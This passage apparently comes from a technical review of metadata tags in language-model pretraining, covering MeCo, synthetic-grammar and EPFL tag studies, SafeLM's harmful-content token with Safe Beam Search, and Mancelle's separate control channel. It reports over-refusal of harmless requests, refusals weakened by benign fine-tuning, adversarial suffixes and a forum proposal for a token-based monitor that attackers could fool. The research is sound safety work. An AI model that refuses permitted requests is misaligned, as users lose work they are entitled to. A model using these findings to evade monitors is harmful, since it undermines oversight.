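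The tags still work after a cooldown, so users who know the format can ask for text in the style of any site in the corpus, while other users get an ordinary model. Anyone can download the model used in the main experiments, PrincetonPLI's *MeCo-1.6B-DCLM-160B*, from Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence and put 4chan's address before a prompt. How toxic its text then becomes is unknown, because Gao and colleagues tested that address only on the four question sets.

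They did not study post-training either. Instruction-tuning data differs far more from ordinary web text than the cooldown data does, and it trains a model to answer in the same manner whatever comes before the question. Instruction tuning might weaken the model's response to a web address much more than the cooldown did, or leave that response intact when the prompt is written as a web page.

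## Which metadata help, and when they hurt (2025 and 2026)

Gao and colleagues got about the same gain from using web addresses, random strings or topics written by a language model as tags, and they could not explain why any of them helped. Other researchers have compared more kinds of tag, on web text and on artificial text whose hidden structure they designed. Some tags did not improve the model, and some made it worse when the prompt was short.

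### One token in front of the useful facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already suggested that tags help a model concentrate on good sources. They invented people, gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and turned these facts into short biographies with varied wording. They then trained models from scratch on only these biographies. Each person's facts amount to about 48 bits, so they could calculate from a model's loss how many bits it had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each person appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

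Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training text junk. The junk biographies described people from a separate pool of 100 million, so the same person rarely appeared twice. Each person in the useful biographies still appeared 100 times, but the model's capacity for facts about them fell by a factor of up to 20. By this measure, a model with 100 million parameters could store facts about nearly two million people from clean text, but fewer than 100,000 from the mixture. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two, raising capacity to about 900,000 people.

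Junk did no harm when it repeated facts about the same 1,000 people. The damage seems to come from facts that are never repeated, which training still pushes the model to learn because junk and useful biographies look alike. When the token precedes the useful biographies, the model can learn that only the facts after it are repeated, without anyone labeling the token as good.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested putting the domain name in front of every web page, as MeCo later did, so that a model could learn which sources to prioritise. Their result supports this explanation of why tags help, but their token separated useful text from junk perfectly, whereas a real website usually has some of both. The useful biographies presumably also kept their token when the researchers measured capacity, while MeCo's models did better on prompts with no tag.

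### Artificial grammars

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* looks at what happens when the tag is missing. The researchers generated their training text with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. Each text starts as a single symbol, and each round replaces every symbol with two or three new ones. After five rounds, the text is 32 to 243 symbols long.

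The researchers wrote two sets of rules for each of five rounds. For each text, they picked one set per round at random, which gives 32 possible grammars. These five choices are the metadata, and a model that is given only the finished text has to infer them.

The researchers trained four versions of a 12-layer model. Their tags listed none of the five choices, the first one, the first three or all five, and blank tokens filled the remaining places. The tagged versions also trained without tags, because half of their texts had only blanks.

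The tagged models predicted test text much better with tags than without. On untagged text, all four versions had almost exactly the same loss. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the five choices from the network's activations. Near the start of a text, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five choices, but clearly better than chance on the untagged model. This difference largely disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens.

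In the last test, each model received the beginning of a string and continued it. The table shows the share of continuations that obeyed the rules.

| Choices in the tag | Prompt of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

A tag with one choice did not hurt performance on short prompts and helped a little on longer ones. The full tag severely hurt performance on five-token prompts and never clearly helped.

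The drop from 81% to 0% is hard to reconcile with the loss, which was the same for all four models at every position the researchers checked, including the fifth token. Models that predict equally well should also write about equally well. The prompts may explain the discrepancy. The paper defines them as coming from a grammar that merges the two rule sets in each round, so a prompt can combine rules that no training text combined. The drop may therefore partly reflect how the models perform on unfamiliar text. The classifier result does not have this problem.

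### Why a tagged model is worse at detecting the class

A small example shows how tags can weaken detection. Suppose a corpus has two equally common classes. The last word of a text is always "cat" in class A and always "dog" in class B, and the first word is a clue that points to the right class 90% of the time. An untagged model has an average loss of 0.69 on the last word if it ignores the clue and 0.33 if it uses it, so learning the clue lowers the loss by about 0.37 per text on average.

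If every text has a tag that gives its class, the tag alone reduces the loss on the last word to zero. The clue can't reduce it further, so the model never learns to use it. Without the tag, the model then has no basis for choosing between "cat" and "dog". If only half of the texts have the tag, as in the grammar study, the clue reduces the loss by 0.18 per text on average, and the model probably learns to use it more slowly.

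Longer prompts make up for poor detection. Suppose each independent clue in the prompt should multiply the odds of the right class by nine, but the tagged model has learned to multiply them by only three. After one clue, the tagged model gives the right class a probability of 75%, while a well-trained untagged model gives it 90%. After four clues that agree, the probabilities are 98.8% and 99.98%, a gap of about one percentage point.

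The Tokyo researchers explain their results in a similar way. Tagged training improves a model's predictions for each class, because the model sees each class clearly labelled, but makes it worse at inferring the class when the tag is missing. They advise against using metadata more detailed than the model could infer from a typical prompt.

### Addresses, quality scores and topics on web text

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL tested three kinds of metadata on real text. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They put the tag between two marker tokens at the start of each sequence and left it out of the loss. For 10% of the text, chosen at random throughout the run, they put nothing between the markers.

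The tags were the page's full web address, a score for educational quality, a topic such as "Health", and a format such as "Knowledge Article". The quality score had only three values, because the collection excludes pages that score below 3 out of 5. Classifiers chose the topic and the format from lists of 24 each, which gives 576 combinations.

Only the address lowered the loss during training. The group's later experiments showed that part of this drop comes from copying, since the last part of an address often summarizes the page and the model can reuse its words. The table below gives average accuracy on nine sets of questions, with no tag in the prompt.

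| Tag in training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Address, topic and format | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| All of these | 46.2 | 46.0 |

With five worked examples, the model trained with addresses beat the standard model on all nine tasks and matched its final score after training on only 60 billion tokens. The examples improved the score of the model trained with addresses by 0.9 points but did not help the standard model. Without examples, every tag except the plain address lowered the average. The largest drops were on CommonsenseQA, where the model trained with quality scores got 38.3, compared with 42.3 for the standard model.

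Fan and colleagues see this as confirmation of the grammar study, and the pattern fits. But the five examples not only lengthen the prompt, they also show the model what kind of answer the test expects. The harm was also much smaller than in that study, perhaps because even a single question has far more than five tokens. Most of the drops are under one point and seem to come from one model per tag, so only the larger ones deserve much weight.

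Adding a second tag to the address removed the benefit of the address, even though the model could ignore the extra tag. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tags conflict because the extra one groups pages differently from the way the model groups them by address. Another possible explanation, from the grammar study, is that the more a tag reveals, the less the model practises inference from the text.

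### Amplifying a tag with classifier-free guidance

Tags that didn't help the model learn could still help steer it. In the test with five examples, putting a suitable tag in the prompt raised the average from 47.8 to 48.3 for the address model, from 46.7 to 47.5 for the topic model and from 46.6 to 47.0 for the quality model.

A user can also amplify a tag's effect with classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation. For each token, the model predicts the next token twice, once with the tag c and once without it. The two predictions are combined as

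$$\tilde{p}(x_t) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left( \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)}{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \right)^{\gamma}$$

where γ sets the strength. At γ = 0 the tag has no effect, and γ = 1 is ordinary conditional inference. Above 1, the method exaggerates whatever difference the tag makes. Suppose a word has a probability of 1% without the tag and 4% with it. The ratio is 4, so γ = 1.5 raises the word to 8% and γ = 2 to 16%, before rescaling to make all the probabilities sum to 1. A word that the tag lowers from 4% to 1% falls to 0.5% at γ = 1.5.

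By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals p(c | x_{≤t}) / p(c | x_{<t}), the factor by which the new token raises the probability that the text belongs to class c. The method therefore favours tokens that are typical of the class, as a separate classifier would, but it needs only the language model and requires twice as many predictions.

Fan and colleagues had their models continue prompts about health and history, and GPT-4o rated the continuations from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence and correctness. They used γ = 1.5, the best of several values they tried. For comparison, they put the same tags in front of the standard model's prompts.

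| Subject and tag | Tagged model, no tag | Tagged model, guided | Standard model, no tag | Standard model, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, address of a medical news site | 8.19 | 8.70 | 7.98 | 8.12 |
| Health, topic and format | 8.01 | 9.07 | 7.75 | 7.66 |
| Health, quality score 5 | 8.20 | 8.69 | 8.37 | 8.09 |
| History, address of Britannica | 5.70 | 6.73 | 4.88 | 6.45 |
| History, topic and format | 5.35 | 7.15 | 5.19 | 6.04 |
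| History, quality score 5 | 5.36 | 6.45 | 5.52 | 7.04 |

The standard model's scores without a tag give an idea of the noise. Within each subject, its three scores should be the same because the test doesn't change, but they differ by about 0.6. The standard model also gained a lot from guidance on history, and with the quality score it ended above the tagged model. Only the topic tag shows a clear benefit from tagged training in both subjects. A person can also read the list of topics and choose one, which is harder with millions of addresses.

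Strong guidance makes a model follow the tag even when that makes its output less accurate. Given the tag for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, the topic model continued "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with a struggle for power at guidance strength γ = 1, his taste in makeup at γ = 2, and too much jewellery at γ = 4.

### Coarse and fine tags

Topics didn't speed up learning in the EPFL group's experiments, but Gao and colleagues had found that topics worked nearly as well as URLs. The two groups used different corpora, training schedules and test software. Gao and colleagues also had a language model write free-form topics, while the EPFL group used classifiers that chose from fixed lists.

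In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. They used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as Gao and colleagues to label each page with a topic and a format, in up to two words each. They also replaced the three-value quality score with the classifier's raw score, a whole number from 25 to 50. The model size, corpus and tests were the same as before. The table gives the average scores with five examples for tags placed before the text and, in separate runs, after it. The standard model scored 46.7.

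| Tag | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, 3 values | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, 26 values | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format from fixed lists | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free words | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five fixed tokens, the same for every text | 47.1 | not tested |

Free-form topics helped, but topics from a list didn't. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement with Gao and colleagues. Fan and colleagues conclude that a tag placed before the text has to be fine-grained to speed up learning.

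The number of possible values can't be the whole explanation. The topic lists allow 576 combinations and didn't help, while a quality score with 26 values did. Gao and colleagues got half of the full gain from address endings such as "org" and "com", which are very coarse tags. The gain from five fixed tokens is harder to explain. They are the same in front of every text, so they carry no information about it, yet they gave 0.4 of the address's one-point gain. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the text, and they suggest that the model uses them to store its own estimate of quality. An empty pair of markers gave no gain, so not every prefix helps.

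The averages for tags that beat the standard model each come from three training runs, so they are more reliable than the earlier results. A 0.6-point gap between a fine and a coarse tag is still small. Models produced all the quality scores and topics in this study, so the tags include the models' errors.

NVIDIA's researchers found that tags with exact toxicity scores reduced toxicity far less than a tag with two values, so finer tags are not always better.

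*Beyond URLs* also tests parts of the address separately. The domain name alone scored 47.2, and the rest of the address, which usually describes the page, scored 46.9, both below the full address at 47.7. Gao and colleagues had found no such difference. The opening "https://" scored 46.6, no better than the standard model, although the models trained with full addresses directed most of their attention to it. Attention is therefore a poor guide to which part of a tag is useful.

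### Tags after the text

When the tag comes after the text, the model has to predict it from the document, so the tag stays in the loss. Fan and colleagues hoped that predicting the tag would lead the model to form a better summary of the text. It also trains the model to infer the class from the text, p(c | x), which tags at the front do not do. With the best of these tags, a free-text topic, the model matched the standard model's final score after 80 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

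Fan and colleagues argue that the finer quality score did badly in this position because the model used too much of its capacity to predict it. The averages are weak evidence for this, because the low average depends on one benchmark. The model scored 36.5 on Social IQA, five points below the standard model. If it had matched the standard model there, its average would have been 47.3, as good as the best tag in this position. Fan and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' activations. The finer score made quality easier to predict from the activations and topic harder, which fits their argument better.

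A tag at the end can't be used to steer the model, because it comes after the text it describes. Putting an address at the front and a quality score at the end did no better than using the address alone. Putting both an address and a fine-grained quality score at the front sped up learning early in training, but the final model performed about the same as the standard one.

### Larger models

All of these experiments used small models, and the 8-billion-parameter run by Gao and colleagues still seems to be the largest published comparison of training with and without metadata. The largest known use is in the 196-billion-parameter model described in *Step 3.5 Flash*, which uses 11 billion parameters for each token. StepFun's developers justify their metadata string by citing earlier studies that they read as showing that metadata makes the next token easier to predict. In the grammar study,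 though, that advantage existed only while the tag was present.

StepFun's tests are a reason to be careful about results from small models. Its developers compared training data options on a model with 30 billion parameters because smaller ones didn't reliably predict results at full scale. They report that small models can't memorise rare facts well and so appear to benefit more from repeated data than large ones do. The same might be true of metadata. The evidence from invented biographies concerns how a model uses limited capacity, and a large model has more room for rare facts, so it might gain less from knowing which sources to prioritise.

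## Marking harmful passages: SafeLM (2025 and 2026)

Most tags come before a text, and someone has to choose one when the model generates. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the companies DatologyAI and Gray Swan AI, instead puts a warning token inside harmful text and uses the model's own prediction of that token to steer it. The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers also filtered the corpus, had a language model rewrite harmful pages with explanations, and added invented dialogues and essays that refuse harmful requests and explain why.

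### Scoring text from 0 to 5

The tag depends on a safety score from 0 to 5. A text gets the highest score that applies to it:

| Score | Examples from the scoring instructions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No swearing, adult themes, violence or crime |
| 1 | Mild swearing, a passing reference to alcohol |
| 2 | Minor insults, casual financial or medical advice, brief mentions of politics or religion |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence |
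| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal activities |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for crimes, personal data published without consent |

The scale measures whether a text suits a school or a general audience, which is a much broader question than whether it is dangerous. In the worked example, a single sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government scores 4.

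The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages. Running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used two cheaper scorers. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model given the same instructions, and the other was a small text classifier they trained on labelled examples. They kept the higher of the two scores because they cared most about not missing harmful text. The table gives the share of texts each scorer caught, taking GPT-4o-mini's scores as correct.

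| Scorer | Caught, score 1 or more | Caught, score 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of the two | 95% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier | 10% | 26% |
| A profanity checker | 3% | 9% |

If the two scorers made independent mistakes, together they would miss only 15% of the texts that deserve a 3 or more (32% of 48%). They actually miss 25%, so they tend to overlook the same texts. The amount of harmful text left untagged also depends on the cut-off. A cut-off at 1 would miss about 5% but mark mild swearing as harmful, while a cut-off at 3 would miss 25%.

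Maini and colleagues show that taking the higher score also adds false alarms, giving too many harmless pages a score above 0. They include some mistakes by smaller models they tried. One of these models gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for "illegal activity".

False alarms did little harm in Korbak and colleagues' method, where the user only asked for the "good" class. SafeLM uses the tag to reject text during generation, so the model can end up avoiding harmless subjects that the scorers often flag.

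### A warning with no opposite

The researchers insert the token "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in each segment that the scorers flag. The number of insertions is 5% of the segment's length, so a 200-token segment gets ten. Safe text never contains the token.

Unlike the models that Korbak and colleagues trained with a "good" and a "bad" token, SafeLM has no token for safe text. An ordinary prompt therefore looks like the safe text in the training data, and the model needs no cooldown to work without tags. The disadvantage is that a developer can't request safe text by putting a tag in front of the prompt.

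The first tag also comes late, after about 20 tokens on average, because each position has a 5% chance of getting one. The model therefore learns to write the openings of harmful passages without a tag before them. Under Korbak and colleagues' scheme, almost every bad sentence had a "bad" token before it.

But the delay gives the model more practice at recognising harm than a tag in front of the text would. SafeLM has to predict the tag like any other token, as Sam and colleagues explain in their later study of the method. Its loss is lower if it can predict from the text that a tag may come next.

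### The tag as a detector

The model's prediction of the tag therefore doubles as an estimate of whether a text is harmful. In training, the tag has about a 5% chance of coming next at any point in a harmful segment and no chance in a safe one. If y is the text so far and τ is the tag, a model that has learned this exactly predicts

$$p(\tau \mid y) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{harmful} \mid y)$$

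A tag probability of 4% then means the text is about 80% likely to be harmful, and 0.1% means about 2%. This estimate requires no separate classifier, because the model already calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

A 2023 post on an AI safety forum, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, had proposed this kind of monitoring in response to Korbak and colleagues' paper. ("P(doom)" is slang for one's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The post suggests tagging deceitful text in the training data, blocking the tag during generation, and recording the probability the model gave the tag before the block. That probability could serve as a "warning light" at every token, including when a user tries to trick the model into misbehaving. The post also suggests using tags to discard bad branches when a system searches through many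 possible continuations. It reports no experiments and acknowledges that a skilled attacker could probably fool such a detector.

A fixed alarm level would work poorly with SafeLM's tag because the tag is so frequent in harmful training text. With a 5% chance of a tag at each position, a harmful passage of 100 tokens has only a 0.6% chance of containing no tag (0.95 to the power of 100). An ideal model would therefore treat 100 untagged tokens as strong evidence that a text is safe, whatever its subject. Suppose the words alone make the odds 99 to 1 that a passage is harmful. After 100 untagged tokens, the odds fall to about 0.6 to 1, and the tag's probability falls from 5% to under 2%. Generated text normally contains no tags, so the tag's probability would fall as a harmful answer gets longer. A real model may follow this calculation only loosely.

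Comparing continuations with one another avoids the problem. If they all have the same length and no tags, the missing tags lower each one's odds by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

### Safe Beam Search step by step

Maini and colleagues use the tag in this comparative way. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts, called beams, extends all of them at each step and keeps the most probable results. Safe Beam Search adds a check for the tag. With k beams, each step works as follows:

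1. Extend every beam with each of its N most probable next tokens, which gives k × N candidates.
2. For each candidate, run the model one token further and read off the probability that the tag comes next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Of the rest, keep the k candidates with the highest overall probability as the new beams.

When the text is complete, the procedure returns the most probable beam.

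Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt is "My neighbour plays loud music every night, so I", with k = 2 and N = 3. The current beams are "will", with a probability of 0.40, and "asked", with 0.25. Their extensions are:

| Candidate | Probability of the candidate | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "asked him" | 0.125 | 0.2% | Kept |
| "will kill" | 0.120 | 4.1% | Discarded for its tag probability |
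| "will smash" | 0.100 | 3.0% | Discarded for its tag probability |
| "will talk" | 0.080 | 0.1% | Kept |
| "asked a" | 0.050 | 0.5% | Too improbable |
| "asked someone" | 0.040 | 1.2% | Discarded for its tag probability |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "asked him" and "will kill". Safe Beam Search drops the three candidates with the highest tag probabilities and then keeps "asked him" and "will talk". It also loses "asked someone", which might have led to asking someone for advice.

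The procedure always discards half of the candidates. If all six were harmful, three would remain, and the model would continue with the two most likely of those. If all six were harmless, the procedure would still discard three because of tiny differences in tag probability. It also chooses only among the N most likely tokens, so it can't produce a refusal unless a refusal begins with one of them.

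Maini and colleagues call the check lightweight but report no measurements of the computation it adds. Its steps imply at least twice the computation of ordinary beam search, which runs the model on k texts for every new token. Safe Beam Search runs it on all k × N candidates, and N must be at least 2 to leave enough candidates. Sam and colleagues used 10 beams. If N were also 10, the model would process 100 candidates for each new token, compared with 10 for ordinary beam search and one for ordinary sampling. Some of these can run in parallel, but the difference would still be noticeable in a busy service.

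### How much of the improvement comes from the tag

Maini and colleagues' main result is that the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, was 8.4% for a model trained with their whole package and 38.8% for one trained on raw web data. Both models had gone through instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and then through what researchers call benign fine-tuning, in this case on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The maths problems contain nothing about safety, but training on them tends to weaken a model's refusals.

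Maini and colleagues then added their measures one at a time and repeated the test:

| Training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, with rewritten versions of text scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, with dialogues that refuse requests | 25.1% |
| The same, with essays on ethics | 20.0% |
| Whole package, with the tag and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

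The changes to the data account for 18.8 of the 30.4 points, and the tag and the search together account for the other 11.6. This last step is the largest in proportion, removing 58% of the remaining harmful answers, but the gains might have been different if the measures had been added in another order. Maini and colleagues say that the essays brought the largest gain, although by their figures the refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points and the essays by 5.1.

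The last step also changes both the training data and the way the model generates text. Sam and colleagues say they used the same settings. They sampled from the 10 most likely tokens in their standard tests and used beam search only with the tag. Beam search favours the most probable answer, which may often be a refusal for a model trained to refuse, so some of the 11.6 points could come from beam search. Running ordinary beam search on the untagged model would show whether they do, but neither paper reports such a test.

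Before instruction tuning, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The standard model completed 44% of them harmfully, and the model with the whole package 11%. Maini and colleagues describe all models as close to zero after instruction tuning, and the differences returned only with the maths training. But they also write that this training nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate. If the rate ended at 38.8%, it started at about 10%, which isn't close to zero.

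### Tags added only in fine-tuning

A developer could save a lot of money by adding the tag to a finished model instead of pretraining a new one. Maini and colleagues cite two earlier groups that had used special tokens this way, and tested the idea by giving a standard pretrained model tagged harmful text only during instruction tuning. After the maths training, that model's attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model that had seen tags throughout pretraining.

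They conclude that tags taught in fine-tuning are brittle, but the comparison seems to overstate this. The 8% matches the result for the whole package, which includes the rewritten pages, refusals and essays, while the model that learned the tag in fine-tuning apparently had none of these in pretraining. Those measures alone had brought the rate down to 20.0%. The late tag still lowered the rate by about 9 points from the 38.8% of a standard model without tags. A fair test would train both models on the same data and vary only the point at which the tag is introduced.

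Maini and colleagues also used tags when instruction-tuning the model that had seen them in pretraining. They tagged about a tenth of the harmful examples from one safety dataset so that the model would keep interpreting the tag correctly. Their results therefore don't show whether a tag learned in pretraining would still work after instruction tuning without tagged examples. Safe Beam Search did still work after a round of maths training without tags, which suggests that the model's grasp of the tag lasts through that kind of training.

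The researchers tried inserting the tag at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. A trade-off could plausibly explain this. At 10%, half of all harmful passages have a tag within the first seven tokens, so the model seldom has to recognise a longer passage by its words. At 3%, half have a tag within about 23 tokens, but the model sees fewer tags in total. The researchers tested only three rates, and the best one could easily differ for a larger model or a different scorer.

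### Harmless requests

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing everything. To check for this, Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, from a collection called PHTest, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. They report that their safety measures did not reduce helpfulness, but elsewhere in the paper they report a modest loss from over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

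Sam and colleagues' results suggest that the loss comes with Safe Beam Search. On ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, models that had the safety measures from early in pretraining refused slightly less often with ordinary sampling. With Safe Beam Search, the same models refused slightly more often, although a larger share of their remaining answers was helpful. This would be expected if the tag also marks some harmless text, since ordinary sampling doesn't use the tag.

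Sometimes the model writes the tag itself, and generation stops there. Sam and colleagues count these cases separately and suggest that a developer replace the incomplete answer with a standard refusal.

The claim that general ability does not suffer rests on limited evidence. Maini and colleagues compare benchmark scores for models trained on raw data, on text scoring 0, and on the rewritten pages, refusals and essays. The averages range from 42.7% to 43.5%, but the comparison does not separately list a model trained with the tag. On two of the nine tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, all of the models score close to chance (25% and 20%), so these tests couldn't have revealed a loss.

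### When to start tagging

In Sam and colleagues' timing experiment, described earlier, the best time to introduce the tag depended on whether generation used Safe Beam Search. The table shows which starting point (0%, 20% or 60% of the way through the run) gave the safest model at each stage of training and under attack.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
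| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Against suffixes optimised for each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

A developer who plans to use Safe Beam Search should tag from the beginning, unless optimised attacks are the main concern. With ordinary sampling, a model trained only on safe text for the whole run was the least safe after pretraining.

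Sam and colleagues suggest that the search needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and that more training with the tag strengthens it. A model that starts this training 60% of the way through pretraining has 240 billion tokens to learn the link, compared with 600 billion for one that starts at the beginning. For ordinary sampling, they suggest that a model may need a good general grasp of language before safety training can work. They tested neither explanation directly.

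The researchers trained simple classifiers on 500 safe and 500 harmful web texts to tell the two apart using the models' last-layer activations. The classifiers worked best on models that had the tag from the start. Without the tag, starting the other measures early helped only slightly. The tag therefore seems to sharpen the model's internal distinction between safe and harmful text. But the test's labels come from the same scoring instructions as the tags, so the classifiers partly measured how well the models had learned that scale.

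Each of these pretraining runs took six to seven days on 32 H100 GPUs, or roughly 5,000 GPU hours. Repeating a run with a different random seed therefore takes a lot of computing, and the variation that Sam and colleagues report comes from repeated sampling and from retraining the classifiers.

### The released model and the tag

SafeLM is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and change it. It isn't clear whether the released version was trained with the tag. The tag appears neither in the description of locuslab's *safelm 1.7b* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face nor in the full model name in the sample code. The description lists scoring, rewriting and refusal training, and the name refers to rewriting, refusals and moral education.

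In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to pass SafeLM's safety on to other models. A standard model writes answers to prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and training moves that model's next-token probabilities towards SafeLM's. The paper mentions neither the tag nor Safe Beam Search.

Shang and colleagues tested SafeLM with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Its average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests rose from 0.16% to 0.80% after the maths training. The rate for SmolLM2, the standard model of the same size and design, rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. The standard model that learned from SafeLM reached 5.16%. SafeLM's result is far below the 8.4% that Maini and colleagues measured with the tag in use. The two tests are not directly comparable, but under greedy decoding the tag may add very little protection beyond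 that of the rewritten pages and refusals.

They also found that SafeLM averaged only 27.4% on four tests of general ability, against 48.0% for SmolLM2, and they treat the gap as a possible downside of safety pretraining. But Maini and colleagues reported that their model trained on raw web data, with no safety measures, averaged 27.7% on the same tests, so the gap more likely comes from other differences in how SmolLM2 and SafeLM were pretrained.

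Even if the released SafeLM can use the tag, Shang and colleagues' method would probably not transfer that ability to another model. When the two models share a vocabulary, the method compares only the 16 tokens that are most probable under the model being trained at each position. The tag would almost never be among them, because that model has not been trained on it. The model can learn to refuse as SafeLM does, but a developer who also wants the detector would have to teach the tag separately.

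## Moving the tag out of the text: Mancelle (2026)

SafeLM's warning token, like nearly every tag described so far, sits in the same stream of tokens as the text, so whoever writes the text can include something that outweighs it. In the adversarial tests by Korbak and colleagues, a list of invented email addresses outweighed the "good" token.

Castillo and colleagues, at MIT, Harvard and the Cambridge-Boston Alignment Initiative, built Mancelle, a model that receives its tags separately from its text. They attribute many failures of current models to using one input for both instructions and data, which lets text the model should only read act as a command. Mancelle is named after one of the earliest cars with a steering wheel and has two versions, with 3 billion and 400 million parameters.

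### From a segment of text to a signal

Mancelle's tags come from inside another language model. As a network processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations, and a single activation usually responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, given by Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), is that a model has to represent more features than it has neurons.

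A sparse autoencoder is a simple second network that separates the mixture. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, then tries to reconstruct the originals from that list. Its training favours having only a few entries active at once, so each entry tends to respond to one recognisable feature, such as mentions of mortgages, although many remain hard to interpret.

Castillo and colleagues used a published sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, made for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They split the web pages of FineWeb-Edu into segments of 128 tokens and ran each segment through Gemma separately, so that the features would describe only that segment. They counted a feature as present if it was active at any token in the segment.

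By this rule an average segment contains more than 1,000 features, many of them redundant or meaningless. The researchers cut them down in three steps:

1. They dropped features that occur in fewer than 0.001% or more than half of all segments, and features that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged inconsistent or too low-level. This left 16,261. When the researchers checked 150 features themselves, they agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna about 80% of the time.
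2. They merged features with nearly the same description and then grouped related ones. An average segment still contained 423 groups, most of them generic.
3. They chose the groups that best cover the corpus, with a limit of 100 active groups per segment.

The result is 844 units, which together cover 7,208 of the original features. The signal for a segment marks each unit as on, off or unspecified. On average, about 12 units are on, about 11 are off and the rest are unspecified. The number specified varies at random between segments so that the model does not depend on a fixed count. The "on" units are those most active in the segment compared with their usual level.

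A signal like this can contain far more information than a "good" or "bad" token. There are about e⁶¹ ways to choose 12 units out of 844, so by the entropy argument the "on" units alone could lower the loss on a segment by up to 61 nats, compared with 0.69 for a two-valued tag. The real gain must be much smaller, because related units tend to occur together and the earlier text already makes many of them predictable.

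With a large vocabulary, developers also don't have to decide before training which attributes will matter. Adding a control code to CTRL required more training, but with Mancelle a developer can describe a new target by combining existing units. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, which has about 33,000 named concepts built into its architecture, is another attempt at this kind of control.

### A one-way connection

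Mancelle consists of an encoder and a decoder of equal depth and width, with 27 layers each in the larger version. The encoder reads only the signal. The decoder reads and writes the text, and every decoder layer uses cross-attention to retrieve information from the encoder's output. Information doesn't flow back to the encoder, so the text can't alter its representation of the signal. In each segment, the decoder can attend only to that segment's signal, which allows the signal to change within a document.

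An adversarial sentence can still influence the decoder, which reads it as context like any other sentence. The architecture stops the sentence from changing the signal, but the decoder has to learn during training to follow the signal.

### Spliced documents

A model learns this poorly from ordinary documents. If the first two segments are about volcanoes, the third probably is too, so a signal about lava adds little information.

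To give the model a reason to use the signal, Castillo and colleagues cut the corpus at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the continuations. An eight-segment document then has about a two in three chance of at least one abrupt change of subject. If the text jumps from volcanoes to tenancy law, a model without the signal predicts more about volcanoes and has a high loss on the first words about rent, while a model given "tenancy: on" can assign those words a higher probability.

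The "off" units make the contrast sharper. At an ordinary boundary, they are a random sample of the units absent from the segment. At a splice, they are the units that would have been most active in the original continuation but are absent from the actual one. In the example, "lava" would be off.

Mancelle (2026) also trained a 400-million-parameter model on unspliced text. Splicing made steering 12.2% stronger at the highest setting and left fluency unchanged. It made little difference to how well steering withstood adversarial prompts, which is surprising because splicing trains the decoder to follow the signal when the earlier text conflicts with it. Mancelle attributes the small difference to the small models' weak instruction following, which would also make them ignore an adversary's instructions.

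### Generating without a supplied signal

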